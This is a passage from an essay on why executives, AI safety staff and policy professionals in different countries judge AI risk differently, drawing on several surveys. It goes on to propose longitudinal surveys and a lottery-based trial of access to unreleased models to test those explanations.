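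Executives in other industries have a different interest, because they would pay for many of the precautions. In Just Capital's April survey, 59% of the public and 56% of investors thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while 54% of corporate leaders thought 5% or less was appropriate. Executives may be less worried than the public and investors, or they may want to spend the money on other things.

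A person's job also affects which dangers they notice. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described rapid improvements in AI as exciting to optimists and frightening to several people responsible for keeping it safe. Someone who tries every day to make a model misbehave will see more misbehaviour than a colleague who works on making the model faster. Each is responding to real evidence, but only to part of it, so even people in the same company with the same security clearance may not have the same access in practice.

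National debate is the hardest of these explanations to assess. The transatlantic gap Povaddo found is consistent with it, but American and European policy professionals also live under different laws and may know different people in the AI industry. The World Economic Forum's separate survey of executives is better suited to the question because it gives executives in 116 economies the same list of risks. If executives in neighbouring countries with similar use of AI ranked it very differently as a risk, their national debates would be a plausible reason.

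### A survey that could tell them apart

Researchers would first have to ask everyone the same questions. These could cover the probability of a precisely defined disaster by a fixed date, the respondent's greatest worry, and whether they want AI development to slow down. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, the same people Saeri and colleagues surveyed. So one questionnaire can serve very different groups. An independent organisation should collect the answers anonymously, because employees may not trust their employer with them.

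Researchers should survey new employees before their first day and again after three months and a year, to test whether worried people choose these jobs or access to the technology changes their views. If worried people are choosing the jobs, recruits will already be more worried than similar people who took jobs elsewhere. If access matters, recruits' answers will change after they start, and change most when they see a new model. The survey should also follow people who leave, because resignations by worried employees could otherwise look like a drop in concern.

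The same survey could compare safety staff with other staff who have seen the same test results, and follow people who move between teams. It could also record when employees gain full ownership of their shares. If money affects what they say, their answers may change around that date even if the technology has not. To study the effect of national debate, the best comparison would be between people who do similar jobs for the same company in different countries.

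A randomised trial would be the strongest test of whether access to the technology changes how worried people are. An AI company could invite officials and outside researchers to examine an unreleased model and use a lottery to decide who goes first. Everyone would answer questions about their concern before the first visits and again before the second group's turn. The lottery would make the two groups similar in nationality, financial interests and reasons for taking part, so any difference too large to be chance would come from what the first group saw. Visitors would need to choose their own tests, because the company could otherwise pick demonstrations that frighten or reassure them.

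A study would need about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who put the risk at 10% or more. Comparing each person's answers before and after a visit would require fewer people, but probably still more than a handful. Companies already admit a few outsiders, such as the four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Asking these visitors the same questions on their first and last days would be an easy way to start.
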